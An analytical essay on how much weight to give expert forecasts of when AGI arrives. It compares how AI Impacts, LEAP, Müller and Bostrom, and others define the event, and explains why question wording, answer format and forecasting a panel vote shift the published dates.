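# How much weight to give expert opinion on AI timelines when experts differ in what they mean by AI

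## What is an expert predicting when giving a date for AI?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually some version of "as capable as people". Researchers have collected such forecasts for over fifty years. Müller and Bostrom (2016) recount in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that in the early 1970s Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take to build a computer with the intelligence of an adult. The longest-running survey today is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016 among people who publish at the leading AI venues. Its fourth round appeared in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Governments and investors now plan around such forecasts.

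Three results from 2026 appear to conflict. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October, and 22.3% said AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks) already exists. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) expects AGI in 2050 if it comes this century, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Respondents to the latest AI Impacts survey gave either 2042 or 2098, depending on the question, as reported in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). These differences reflect both real disagreement about the future and people forecasting different events under similar names. To separate the two, a reader has to know what goes into a forecast.

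### The parts of a forecast

A usable timeline states an event, a probability, a date, and the conditions the forecaster assumes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) includes all four when reporting the 2023 AI Impacts survey: if science continues undisrupted, respondents put the chance of unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Newspapers tend to report only the 2047 date.

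Müller and Bostrom told their respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* attaches the same condition to its dates. A respondent who thinks a major war fairly likely should give an earlier year than the one they expect, because they were told to leave the war out. It is also unclear what counts as a disruption, and two respondents could easily disagree about whether a treaty that stopped companies from training large models would count.

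LEAP's 2050 carries a condition of another kind. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panel members will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and 2050 is the median date *given* that they do. Multiplying the two gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%. Even odds would come where the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, somewhere between 2050 and the panel's 75% date of 2065. (This is approximate, since the middle answers to two questions need not belong to the same person.)

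Behind such numbers stands a curve. Write *T* for the year in which the event happens and *C* for the conditions; the forecast is then

F(t) = P(T ≤ t | C),

the probability that the event has happened by year *t*. The curve can only rise or stay level, and it need not ever reach 100%. No survey collects the whole of it. AI Impacts gives some respondents fixed probabilities and asks for the years, and gives others fixed years and asks for the probabilities. Each person supplies three points. Analysts then fit a continuous distribution to every person's points and combine the distributions into one, and Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, stresses that both steps take judgement. The headline year from an AI Impacts survey is therefore an output of this procedure, and possibly no respondent wrote it down.

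The word "median" has two meanings here, which causes confusion. For a single forecaster, it is the year by which they think AI is 50% likely to have arrived. For a group, it is the middle answer, with half of the respondents earlier and half later. Müller and Bostrom asked each respondent for a 50% year and reported the group median, 2040. The average was 2081. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, so a few very late answers made the average four decades later without changing the median. Both figures leave out seven people who answered "never" to the 50% question. The median is the better summary, but it doesn't show how far apart the respondents are.

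A forecast of "50% by 2042" means that the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to happen by 2042 as to happen later or never, not that they expect it in 2042. The spread of dates is usually more informative than the midpoint. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave median dates of 2022 for a 10% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance, 53 years apart. Anyone who gave a 10% chance by 2022 was not wrong when that year ended without such a machine, because they had given that outcome a 90% chance.

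### What has to arrive

Most of the difficulty is in defining the event being predicted. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) summarise the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter as AI that does "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. They point out that this leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means.

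To avoid annoying anyone with their question, Müller and Bostrom coined the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". They thought that "human-level intelligence" provoked resistance and that "artificial general intelligence" would tie the questionnaire to one camp. One expert still replied that they could not say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they should also have specified "most", since "most professions" could mean most of the professions that exist or the professions most people work in.

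AI Impacts uses the same label, HLMI, for a far higher bar: AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also defines full automation of labor (FAOL) as the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply. Even specialists mix up these definitions. Sarma and colleagues at one point attach Müller and Bostrom's wording to an AI Impacts date, and they describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, although "could be built" concerns only feasibility. They disclose that language models drafted most of their text, which people then checked. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has "better or more cheaply" where AI Impacts has "better and more cheaply". A reader who finds a date for HLMI should check the wording that respondents saw.

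Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide these abilities into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and adapt established human tests to measure each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with a serious deficit in long-term memory. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind also grade systems instead of setting a single threshold. Their *Levels of AGI* (2024) sorts systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks, and treats autonomy as a further dimension. A forecaster who uses this scheme has to specify which level a date refers to.

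Holden Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" in 2016 as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition doesn't list tasks the AI must be able to do, so a human-level system that never left the laboratory would not qualify, but a less general one could if its effects were large enough. Later modellers often turned the definition into something measurable, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

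LEAP's definition is the most detailed of these. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every primarily non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks.

These definitions differ on five points.

| Definition | Share of tasks | Human standard | Physical work | Cost | Possible, deployed or changing society |
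|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Human level | Not specified | Not specified | Possible |
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | Most professions | Typical human | Not excluded | Not specified | Possible |
| HLMI, AI Impacts | Every task | Human workers | Included | Below human workers | Possible |
| FAOL, AI Impacts | Every occupation | Human workers | Included | Below human workers | Possible |
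| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive domains | Well-educated adult | Outside the cognitive focus | Not specified | Possible |
| Morris and colleagues | Graded from narrow to general | Graded by level | Depends on the tasks chosen | Not specified | Possible |
| AGI, LEAP | 90% of non-physical tasks in each non-physical job | 90th-percentile professional | Excluded | Up to five times human labour | On sale |
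| Transformative AI, Karnofsky | None | None | Not specified | Not specified | Changing society |

A forecast of when AI will be able to do every task depends on the last task it learns to do, while a forecast about most professions depends on how well it does ordinary work. If one unusual task takes AI thirty years longer than all the others, the date for every task will be thirty years later, but the date for most professions will hardly change.

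The choice of which people AI must match can shift a date just as much. Müller and Bostrom's sentence could mean a typical person, who cannot do surgery, or a typical surgeon, who can. Some forecasters use a higher standard still. Sarma and colleagues describe one definition, "top-human-expert-dominating AI", under which a system has to match or beat the best professionals at virtually all cognitive work.

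The AGI question on the forecasting site Metaculus covers physical work, since it includes general robotic abilities. 80,000 Hours objects that this makes the definition too strict, because robotics lags behind, but also that the definition is too lax, because a system could meet it without being able to run long projects or come up with new scientific ideas. Both objections seem fair. Definitions therefore can't be ranked from easy to hard, since one may require advanced robotics but little research ability.

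Cost gets the least attention. A machine that did an accountant's job for three times an accountant's salary would meet LEAP's cost limit but not the AI Impacts one. If a definition has no cost limit, a single enormously expensive demonstration would satisfy it, and could come years before anyone found the machine worth using.

### Possible, in use, or already felt

Differences in the last column of the table can make experts seem to disagree when they don't. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. *Capability existence* is when a system first has the ability, probably inside the company that made it. *Operational deployment* comes when people have built it into widely used products and ways of working. *Societal transformation* begins when the effects on productivity, jobs or national security are large enough to measure. LEAP's requirement that the system be on sale falls between the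 first two.

Suppose a computer scientist predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both could be right. A laboratory might have a system in 2030 that can do most office work. The company would then test it and put it on the market, regulators would decide where firms may use it, and firms would slowly rebuild their procedures around it, so employment figures might not start to move until 2045. AI researchers mostly forecast when such a system will exist, and economists mostly forecast when its use will affect the economy, but both often use the term "AGI".

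Experts also have to forecast how long the gap will be. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after first adoption. They contrast this with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since a count of users measures deployment and the factory figures measure transformation, but software clearly spreads faster than electric motors did. Sarma and colleagues also raise the possibility that very capable AI would help to deploy itself, which no earlier technology could do.

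The same forecaster can hold both dates. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. It separately forecasts the "diffusion gap", the time from that point until AI actually does half of those jobs, giving a 25% chance that the gap is less than three years and a 50% chance that it is less than ten. Adding the two medians gives roughly 2044, though medians do not strictly add. That is close to the economist's date, while the post's AGI date is not far from the computer scientist's.

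Such pairs of forecasts may still conflict. The economist may also doubt that the system will exist in 2030, and the only way to find out is to ask about each stage separately. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study done at the AI company Anthropic, took a similar approach with the company's staff and American adults. It found that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups seem to disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, and much less about how a given level of capability would affect jobs. Most of the respondents are not AI experts, so the finding does not settle how researchers and economists differ.

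### Narrow and general systems

Definitions of AGI also assume a contrast with narrow systems, which people build or train for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or filtering spam. A general system can handle many kinds of task, including some for which nobody specifically prepared it. In 2016 Müller and Bostrom could still describe most AI research as work on specific scientific and engineering problems, with general AI as "merely a long-term guiding idea" that only a small minority pursued directly. The boundary was fairly easy to see then, because improving a chess program did not make it any better at translation.

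Large language models have blurred the line between narrow and general AI. Developers train such a model largely on predicting text, and the same model can then translate, write software, summarise contracts and answer exam questions without being built separately for each job. Progress also appears to arrive across many tasks together. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how AI did on more than 6,000 work tasks. It found that performance rose broadly, with little sign of abrupt jumps confined to narrow sets of tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate went from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The study covered only text-based tasks that a language model could in principle address, so this finding does not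 extend to hands-on work such as plumbing or nursing.

People now disagree about whether that much breadth counts as "general". Early in 2026 a group of scholars from philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science argued in the journal *Nature* that current language models already are AGI, as reported in EuroZprávy.cz's *Je hotovo. Umělá inteligence dosáhla lidské úrovně, tvrdí část vědců*. They argue that no person, not even Einstein, is an expert in every field, yet everyone grants that people have general intelligence, so requiring a machine to master every task applies a standard that no human meets. They also argue that general intelligence doesn't require a body, since Stephen Hawking's physical limits did not make him less intelligent.

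This argument has some force as a claim about the word "general", although critics can point to the uneven test profiles that Hendrycks and colleagues report. Few well-educated adults have a long-term memory as poor as that of the models tested. The argument has no bearing on when machines will do every job better and more cheaply than people. Someone who accepts the *Nature* article's argument and an AI Impacts respondent who answers 2098 could agree about everything that today's models can and cannot do.

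## How far does the wording of the question move the answer?

Two respondents to an AI Impacts survey can hold the same view of AI and still give dates half a century apart because they answered different questions. AI Impacts randomly assigns each person a version of the question to find out how much the phrasing affects the answers. In 2023, 1,714 researchers gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 gave dates for full automation of labor (FAOL). Because the assignment was random, each group should contain about the same mix of optimists and sceptics, so a difference far larger than sampling noise has to come from what the two groups read.

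Katja Grace, who leads the survey, describes the rest of its design in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her team writes individually to every author it can reach from a set of top publication venues, keeps the invitation vague about the topic, and pays people to take part. The team tested the questions by having people talk aloud as they worked out what each one meant, and it has kept the wording almost identical since 2016. People most often skipped the question about when machines could take over the job of AI researcher, but 90% of those who saw it still answered, so selective skipping can't account for much of what follows.

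AI Impacts drew respondents from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in its first two rounds, and has drawn them from six venues since 2023. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, people from the four new venues answered much like people from the original two, so the change probably matters little for comparisons over time.

### The two questions

Before giving their dates, respondents in the HLMI group read that HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts told them to ignore aspects of tasks for which being human is "intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member. A machine that weighed evidence better than any juror would therefore meet the standard for that task, even if no court would seat it. AI Impacts also told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to assume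 that science would continue undisrupted.

The FAOL group answered several other questions before the one about FAOL. They first read that an occupation becomes fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, with the same instructions about jury members and feasibility. They then estimated when this would happen for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and for an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable. Finally, they estimated when FAOL itself would arrive, the point at which every occupation would be fully automatable. They were not told to assume that science would continue undisturbed.

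Both questions set the same standard for quality and cost, and both leave out law, custom and some customers' preference for dealing with a person. If anything, the FAOL definition is slightly easier to satisfy, because it only requires that the machines *could be built*. It even uses "the task" to mean an occupation.

### The dates

| Survey | Respondents, all questions | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap | FAOL wait as a multiple of HLMI wait |
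|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the dates for the first three rounds, and Portfolio gives those for the fourth. AI Impacts collected the newest answers in December 2024, so even the last row is nearly two years old.

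Some accounts, including Portfolio's, give 2059 as the 2022 estimate for HLMI, which is the figure AI Impacts originally published. The estimate later moved to 2060 without anyone changing their mind. A footnote in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* attributes the difference to small changes in the code and data cleaning.

The table gives 2136 as the 2016 date for FAOL. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on that round, lists the median answers as 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. A hundred years from 2016 is 2116, two decades earlier than the table's date. The dates differ because the 100 years is the median of the raw answers, while 2136 comes from fitted and averaged curves. Comparing the raw 2116 from 2016 with the averaged 2116 from 2023 would wrongly suggest that nothing had changed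 in seven years.

The typical researcher whom AI Impacts asked for a number of years wrote down about a century, so the late FAOL dates are not an artifact of the curve-fitting.

Since 2022, the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts has fallen from 104 years to 56. But respondents now expect both events sooner, and the gap has grown relative to the time remaining. The 2024 respondents put FAOL about four times as far away as HLMI, the highest multiple of any round.

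The two groups also differed in when they expected a 10% chance, not just a 50% chance. In 2023 the HLMI group gave 2027, four years away, while the FAOL group gave 2037, fourteen years away.

### Why the order is backwards

Some gap between two different questions would be unremarkable. What makes this one a puzzle is its direction.

An occupation is made up of tasks. A nurse, for example, takes blood, checks doses and calms frightened patients. Deciding what to do next and coordinating the work are tasks too. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can therefore do every occupation better and more cheaply. HLMI thus implies FAOL, and FAOL should arrive at the same time or sooner.

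To put this more exactly, let *T*ᵢ be the year in which machines master task *i*. HLMI has to wait for the last task of all:

T(HLMI) = max *T*ᵢ over every task.

An occupation has to wait for the last of its own tasks, and FAOL has to wait for the last occupation. Every task in an occupation is also on the full list of tasks, so T(FAOL) ≤ T(HLMI), and for any year *t*

P(T(FAOL) ≤ t) ≥ P(T(HLMI) ≤ t).

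Someone with consistent beliefs should therefore give FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI in every year. If each person's curves meet this condition, the average of their curves does too. The survey results don't meet it at either the 10% or the 50% mark, and the 50% dates have failed to meet it in all four rounds.

Supposing that a job is more than its tasks doesn't do much to resolve the problem. A job might also include taking responsibility for the outcome, or the trust that clients build up over years of dealing with the same person. But each of these is either something a machine could do, which makes it a task, or an advantage of being human, which respondents are told to ignore in both questions.

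*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* called the gap surprising, and AI Impacts said there that it did not know the cause. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts was still unsure after the 2024 round, but thought that differences in the definitions and in how the questions were asked might explain part of the gap.

### What could produce the gap?

Random assignment shows that the FAOL block of questions as a whole produces later dates than the HLMI block. It can't show which difference between the blocks is responsible, because everyone who was asked about occupations also answered the preliminary questions and was not given the assumption about science. But other answers in the same survey narrow the possibilities.

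**The missing assumption.** FAOL respondents were free to allow for wars, collapses and bans on research, and HLMI respondents were not. AI Impacts mentions this as a possible cause. To see whether it could be the main one, take the 2023 figures. The HLMI group gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047, and a straight line between those points puts them at about 30% by 2037. The FAOL group gave 10% by 2037. If disruption explains the whole difference, then the chance *d* of a disruption that blocks the technology has to satisfy

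(1 − d) × 30% = 10%,

which gives *d* = 2/3. Researchers would have to think it twice as likely as not that some catastrophe or ban would stop AI within fourteen years. If they expected disruptions merely to delay the technology, the chance would have to be higher still. The straight line is crude, but no reasonable curve through those points would rescue the explanation. The missing assumption may add some years to the FAOL date and surely does not add seventy.

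The preprint suggests that people may picture hands-on work when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks. AI Impacts also asked its 2023 respondents when each of 39 specific tasks would be feasible. They gave a 50% chance that a machine could install the electrical wiring in a new home within 17 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI. Wiring a house is very physical work, so remembering to include it should not have pushed anyone's answer past the HLMI date, let alone to 2116. Some manual work, perhaps surgery, may be much harder to automate than wiring. But when the FAOL group named jobs they expected to be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56.

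**Law, trust and adoption.** The word "occupation" may make people think of licences, unions, lawsuits and customers who want to deal with a person, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. AI Impacts takes this explanation seriously because of what people said when they thought aloud while answering the questions in testing. The mistake would be easy to make, because automating a job brings to mind layoffs rather than the engineering problem that automating a task suggests.

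I would expect this to show up in the dates for individual jobs, and mostly it doesn't.

The chart of the 2023 results shows truck driver and retail salesperson among the milestones that respondents expected before about 2040. Driverless lorries face as many legal obstacles and as much public distrust as almost any use of AI, so the word "occupation" evidently doesn't add seventy years by itself. Such obstacles also only partly explain which jobs people expected to go last. They explain healthcare and management (49 answers) reasonably well, but not programming, which doesn't require a licence.

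In 2023, the gap was 10 years at the 10% date and 69 years at the 50% date. A fixed delay for adoption would have pushed both dates back by the same amount. A minority of respondents misreading the question could produce this pattern, but so could a delay that respondents thought might be very short or very long, so adoption remains a plausible contributor.

Before giving a date, everyone in the FAOL group had to think of a job that would resist automation, while nobody in the HLMI group had to think of the hardest task. This could matter a great deal, because neither event happens until machines can do even the hardest work. People who don't stop to think about that work will probably picture typical work instead and give too early a date.

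The 2023 answers about specific tasks suggest that the HLMI group did something like this. Respondents gave even odds that a machine could research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper within 19 years, prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22, and solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27. The figure for HLMI, which covers *every* task, was 24 years. The later date for the Millennium problem doesn't strictly contradict this, because HLMI only requires machines to beat human workers, who haven't solved those problems either. The date for theorems is harder to reconcile with HLMI, because it leaves only two more years for everything else that people do for a living.

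Uncertainty makes this worse. If three tasks each have a 50% chance of being feasible by some year, and progress on each is independent, the chance that all three are feasible by then is only one in eight. Progress in AI is not independent in this way, since one advance can help with many tasks. But HLMI covers thousands of tasks, and its 50% date could be so close to those of its harder parts only if nearly all of them became feasible at about the same time. The HLMI date, which looks too early, may therefore be odder than the FAOL date, which looks too late.

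Changes between survey rounds also suggest that respondents don't derive their HLMI dates from their forecasts for individual tasks. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier, while the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds moved only one year earlier on average. Most of those tasks were forecast to be less than ten years away, so the small change is not very surprising. More surprisingly, 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016 had moved later in the newer rounds, even as HLMI moved earlier. These shifts could be consistent if the hardest tasks had moved earlier while the easier ones moved later. A simpler reading is that respondents report a general impression of how fast AI is moving.

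One result favours the HLMI date over the FAOL date. AI Impacts asked people how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. If someone thinks their area has covered a fifth of the distance in their five years there, it would have 20 years to go at the same pace. The median projection from these answers was 19 years, much closer to the 24 for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This result deserves limited weight, because the HLMI date depends on the slowest area and 19 years is the median. On the other hand, the projection ignores acceleration, and 60% of respondents said that their area had moved faster in the second half of their time in it.

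Respondents may take "task" to mean something short and well specified, with a clear end, like a benchmark item. The survey itself includes many such tasks, including folding laundry and assembling a Lego set from instructions. A job also involves pursuing vague goals for months and noticing when the plan has stopped making sense. Someone who reads high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as "every well-specified task" can therefore put it decades before full automation of labor (FAOL) without contradicting themselves, although they have not answered the question as written.

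This would also explain why the HLMI date is so close to the dates for specific tasks, so the published results can't separate this explanation from the effect of thinking about the hardest case first. AI Impacts could test the two with a small experiment that puts the FAOL question to some people without any preliminary questions and asks others, before they date HLMI, to name the last task that machines will master. The preliminary questions would be the cause of the gap if the two dates then moved closer together, and the words "task" and "occupation" would be the cause if the dates stayed apart.

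A smaller check is possible using the anonymised survey responses that AI Impacts has released. Each FAOL respondent gave a date for FAOL and a date for a job they expected to be among the last automated. If the FAOL date is usually close to the job's date, people were probably reasoning from that job. If it is usually much later, something else about the phrase "full automation of labor" is affecting their answers.

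### Asking for a year or for a probability

The second wording effect comes from the format of the answer, not from what the question says AI must be able to do. Half of the respondents give years for fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), and the other half give probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Each person uses one format throughout.

The two formats ask for points on the same curve, so someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should answer "20 years" in the first and "50%" in the second. In 2023, randomly chosen halves of the same population were given the same definition of HLMI but different formats. People who supplied the years put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040, while for people who supplied the probabilities it was twice as far away, 34 years, in 2057.

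The effect ran in the same direction in 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts says it doesn't know which format is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight, which puts the combined estimate at 2047, between 2040 and 2057. Equal weighting is a sensible default, but it gives no reason to think the truth lies in the middle.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers no explanation for the effect. The formats may affect doubters differently. A person who thinks that HLMI may never arrive can easily write "20%" beside a date 50 years ahead, but the other format asks for a year by which HLMI is 90% likely and gives no obvious way to say that there isn't one. The dates on the form may also suggest to respondents that 50 years is a normal period to consider. Either way, many respondents seem not to have a settled curve in mind, and to work one out from whatever the form gives them.

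The 17-year difference between formats is larger than the 13-year drop in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023, which got far more attention. The format does not seem to explain that drop, because AI Impacts used the same mix of formats both times. The drop also remained when AI Impacts compared only the respondents who gave years, and it was very unlikely to be chance (p = .0001). Even the longer of the two 2023 estimates, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years. Surveys that repeat the same questions can therefore show a change in opinion even when the dates themselves are doubtful.

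Differences in question format can also distort comparisons between surveys. Müller and Bostrom asked only for the years that went with fixed probabilities, the format that produces earlier dates. Their 2040 is therefore better compared with the 2040 that AI Impacts got in that format than with its headline figure of 2047. Even then, the two surveys differed in how they defined HLMI and combined the answers.

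### How readers add to the confusion

Policymakers usually receive these dates with a summary of the definitions, and the summary can be wrong. The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues reports the numbers correctly, but it says that FAOL requires deployment, which contradicts the instruction to consider only feasibility. FAOL could arrive before any company had replaced a worker, provided that the machines to do so could be built.

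A labour ministry that made this mistake, taking 2047 as the date for capability and 2116 as the date for deployment, would wrongly conclude that researchers expect society to have about seventy years to adjust. AI Impacts asked neither group about deployment. It suspects that some of its respondents misread the question in the same way, so the review's description may match what a few of them had in mind, though not what they were asked.

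The review also mistakenly attaches Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI to an AI Impacts date. This lowers the bar from every task to most professions and drops the requirement that machines be cheaper than human workers. A reader would then think that researchers saw only even odds of a machine with ordinary professional competence by 2047. But anyone who gives even odds to the harder event by that year has to give at least even odds to the easier one, and would probably give it an earlier date.

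Together, the two slips also make the 69-year gap seem less puzzling than it is. The gap would be natural if HLMI meant ordinary competence in most professions and FAOL meant that machines had actually taken over every job, but the respondents saw neither of those definitions.

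## How much disagreement remains when everyone is given the same definition?

People given the same written definition of AGI can still interpret it differently, so it helps to have a test for whether their remaining disagreement is about words or about the future.

### Taking the word away

Philosophers call a dispute verbal when the people in it agree on the facts and differ only over how to describe them. David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) starts with an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and bystanders argue about whether he goes round the squirrel. They have nothing left to argue about once they agree on what "going round" means. He goes round the squirrel if it means passing north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it.

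Chalmers counts a dispute over a sentence as verbal when it arises *wholly* from a disagreement about what some expression in the sentence means. One can test for this by banning the expression and asking both sides to state their disagreement without it. If they can, at least part of the disagreement was about the world.

Suppose Ana says that AGI already exists and Ben says that it doesn't. To find out whether they disagree about more than the word, they restate their views without "AGI" or similarly ambiguous terms such as "human-level" and "general intelligence". Ana says that the best language models can write working software and discuss almost any subject. Ben agrees, but says that no current model could take over an accountant's job for a year and learn the firm's habits as a new employee would. If Ana accepts that, they were only disagreeing about the word. If she thinks that a current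 model could do the job, they disagree about a fact, and a firm could settle the question by putting a model to work in its accounts department.

The words they use in place of "AGI" can also be ambiguous. Ana might take "can write software" to mean succeeding half the time, while Ben takes it to mean succeeding nearly always, so they would have to name a success rate. They could also agree about what every current system can do and disagree about what the systems of 2030 will do. Their argument over whether AGI already exists would then be about the word's meaning, but an argument over when it will arrive would be partly about facts.

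Some verbal disputes still matter. Chalmers gives the example of a court deciding whether someone broke a law, which may depend on what a word in the law means. The definition of AGI would matter in the same way if a law placed duties on whoever builds it. Sarma and colleagues cite wargames from 2024 in which the players' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI.

It is also easy to wrongly accuse people of arguing about words. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, a later philosophy paper, puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who makes this charge against philosophers, because philosophers usually choose their words with care. The suspicion is more reasonable for researchers ticking a box in a survey, who have less opportunity to choose their words.

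### One definition for a whole panel

LEAP is the best source on how much disagreement remains, because all its panelists get the same detailed definition of AGI. Under that definition, AI must beat a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every office job, within a cost limit. In the wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute based the comparison on how professionals performed in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise if accountants get better at their jobs with AI's help.

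If most of the panel agrees this century that AGI exists, the median expert gives a 25% chance that this happens by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Experts and superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics) both gave an 80% chance of that agreement, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047.

The 26 years between 2039 and 2065 describe how unsure a typical expert is, not the distance between optimistic and pessimistic experts. Every expert on the panel could have given exactly these three dates, in which case they wouldn't disagree. The institute's summary of the wave doesn't report how far apart the individual experts were on this question.

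*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which reports LEAP's first three waves, shows wide disagreement among its 339 experts even when they answered the same question. One question asked whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%. "Substantially help" leaves some room for interpretation, but hardly enough to explain a gap that large. Another question asked what share of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs that AI discovered. A quarter of the experts said more than half, and another quarter said less than a tenth.

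The variation in a set of forecasts can be split into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' central forecasts.

Across all the questions that let people express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation and the experts' own uncertainty for 49%. If the AGI question followed this average and the forecasts were roughly bell-shaped, the experts' 50% dates would be about as spread out as a single expert's range. The middle half of those dates would span about 26 years, perhaps from the late 2030s to the early 2060s. This estimate is rough because many of the other questions were about nearer and more measurable things, such as electricity use in 2030.

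The 2026 wave also included a question that comes close to applying Chalmers's test, because it doesn't mention AGI. The research organisation METR measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. LEAP asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. All three groups were given the same benchmark and success rate, yet the public's median was nine years later than the superforecasters'.

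A precise definition can also get lost after the survey. A footnote in the institute's own post describes the AGI target as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This is stricter than the definition in the body of the post in one way, because top performance is a higher standard than the 90th percentile. It is looser in two other ways, because it sets no cost limit and could be met by a system that is useless in a few occupations. Either event could therefore come first. Panelists probably saw the longer definition, but anyone who relies on the footnote will take 2050 as the date for a different event.

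Even the longer version leaves some decisions to the reader, such as whether to measure 90% of a lawyer's tasks by number, hours or value. A system that drafted every contract but could not run a negotiation might reach 90% by one measure but not by another.

### Forecasting a vote

Strictly speaking, LEAP's panelists did not forecast the arrival of AGI. They forecast that more than half of LEAP's panelists would *agree* that AGI exists. If *A* is the arrival of AGI as defined, and *V* is a majority agreeing that it has arrived, then

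P(V) = P(V | A) × P(A) + P(V | not A) × P(not A).

An expert who thinks AGI is 80% likely before 2100, and trusts the panel to recognise it, will answer 80%. Another might think AGI is 95% likely by then, but see only an 84% chance that most of the panel would acknowledge it, and no chance that they would announce it if it hadn't arrived. That expert would also answer 80%, because 0.95 × 0.84 is about 0.8, and the published figure would not show that the two disagree about how likely AGI is.

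The vote can also change the date a forecaster gives. Someone who expects AGI in 2045, and expects the panel to argue about it for five years, should answer 2050. Someone who expects an impressive product to make panelists declare AGI too soon should give an earlier date than their own. LEAP's planned waves run only through 2028, so panelists also have to imagine who would be voting in 2050.

The institute uses a vote because no existing test determines whether a system beats professionals in every office job, so somebody has to judge. The vote gives a definite result that the institute can use to score the forecasts.

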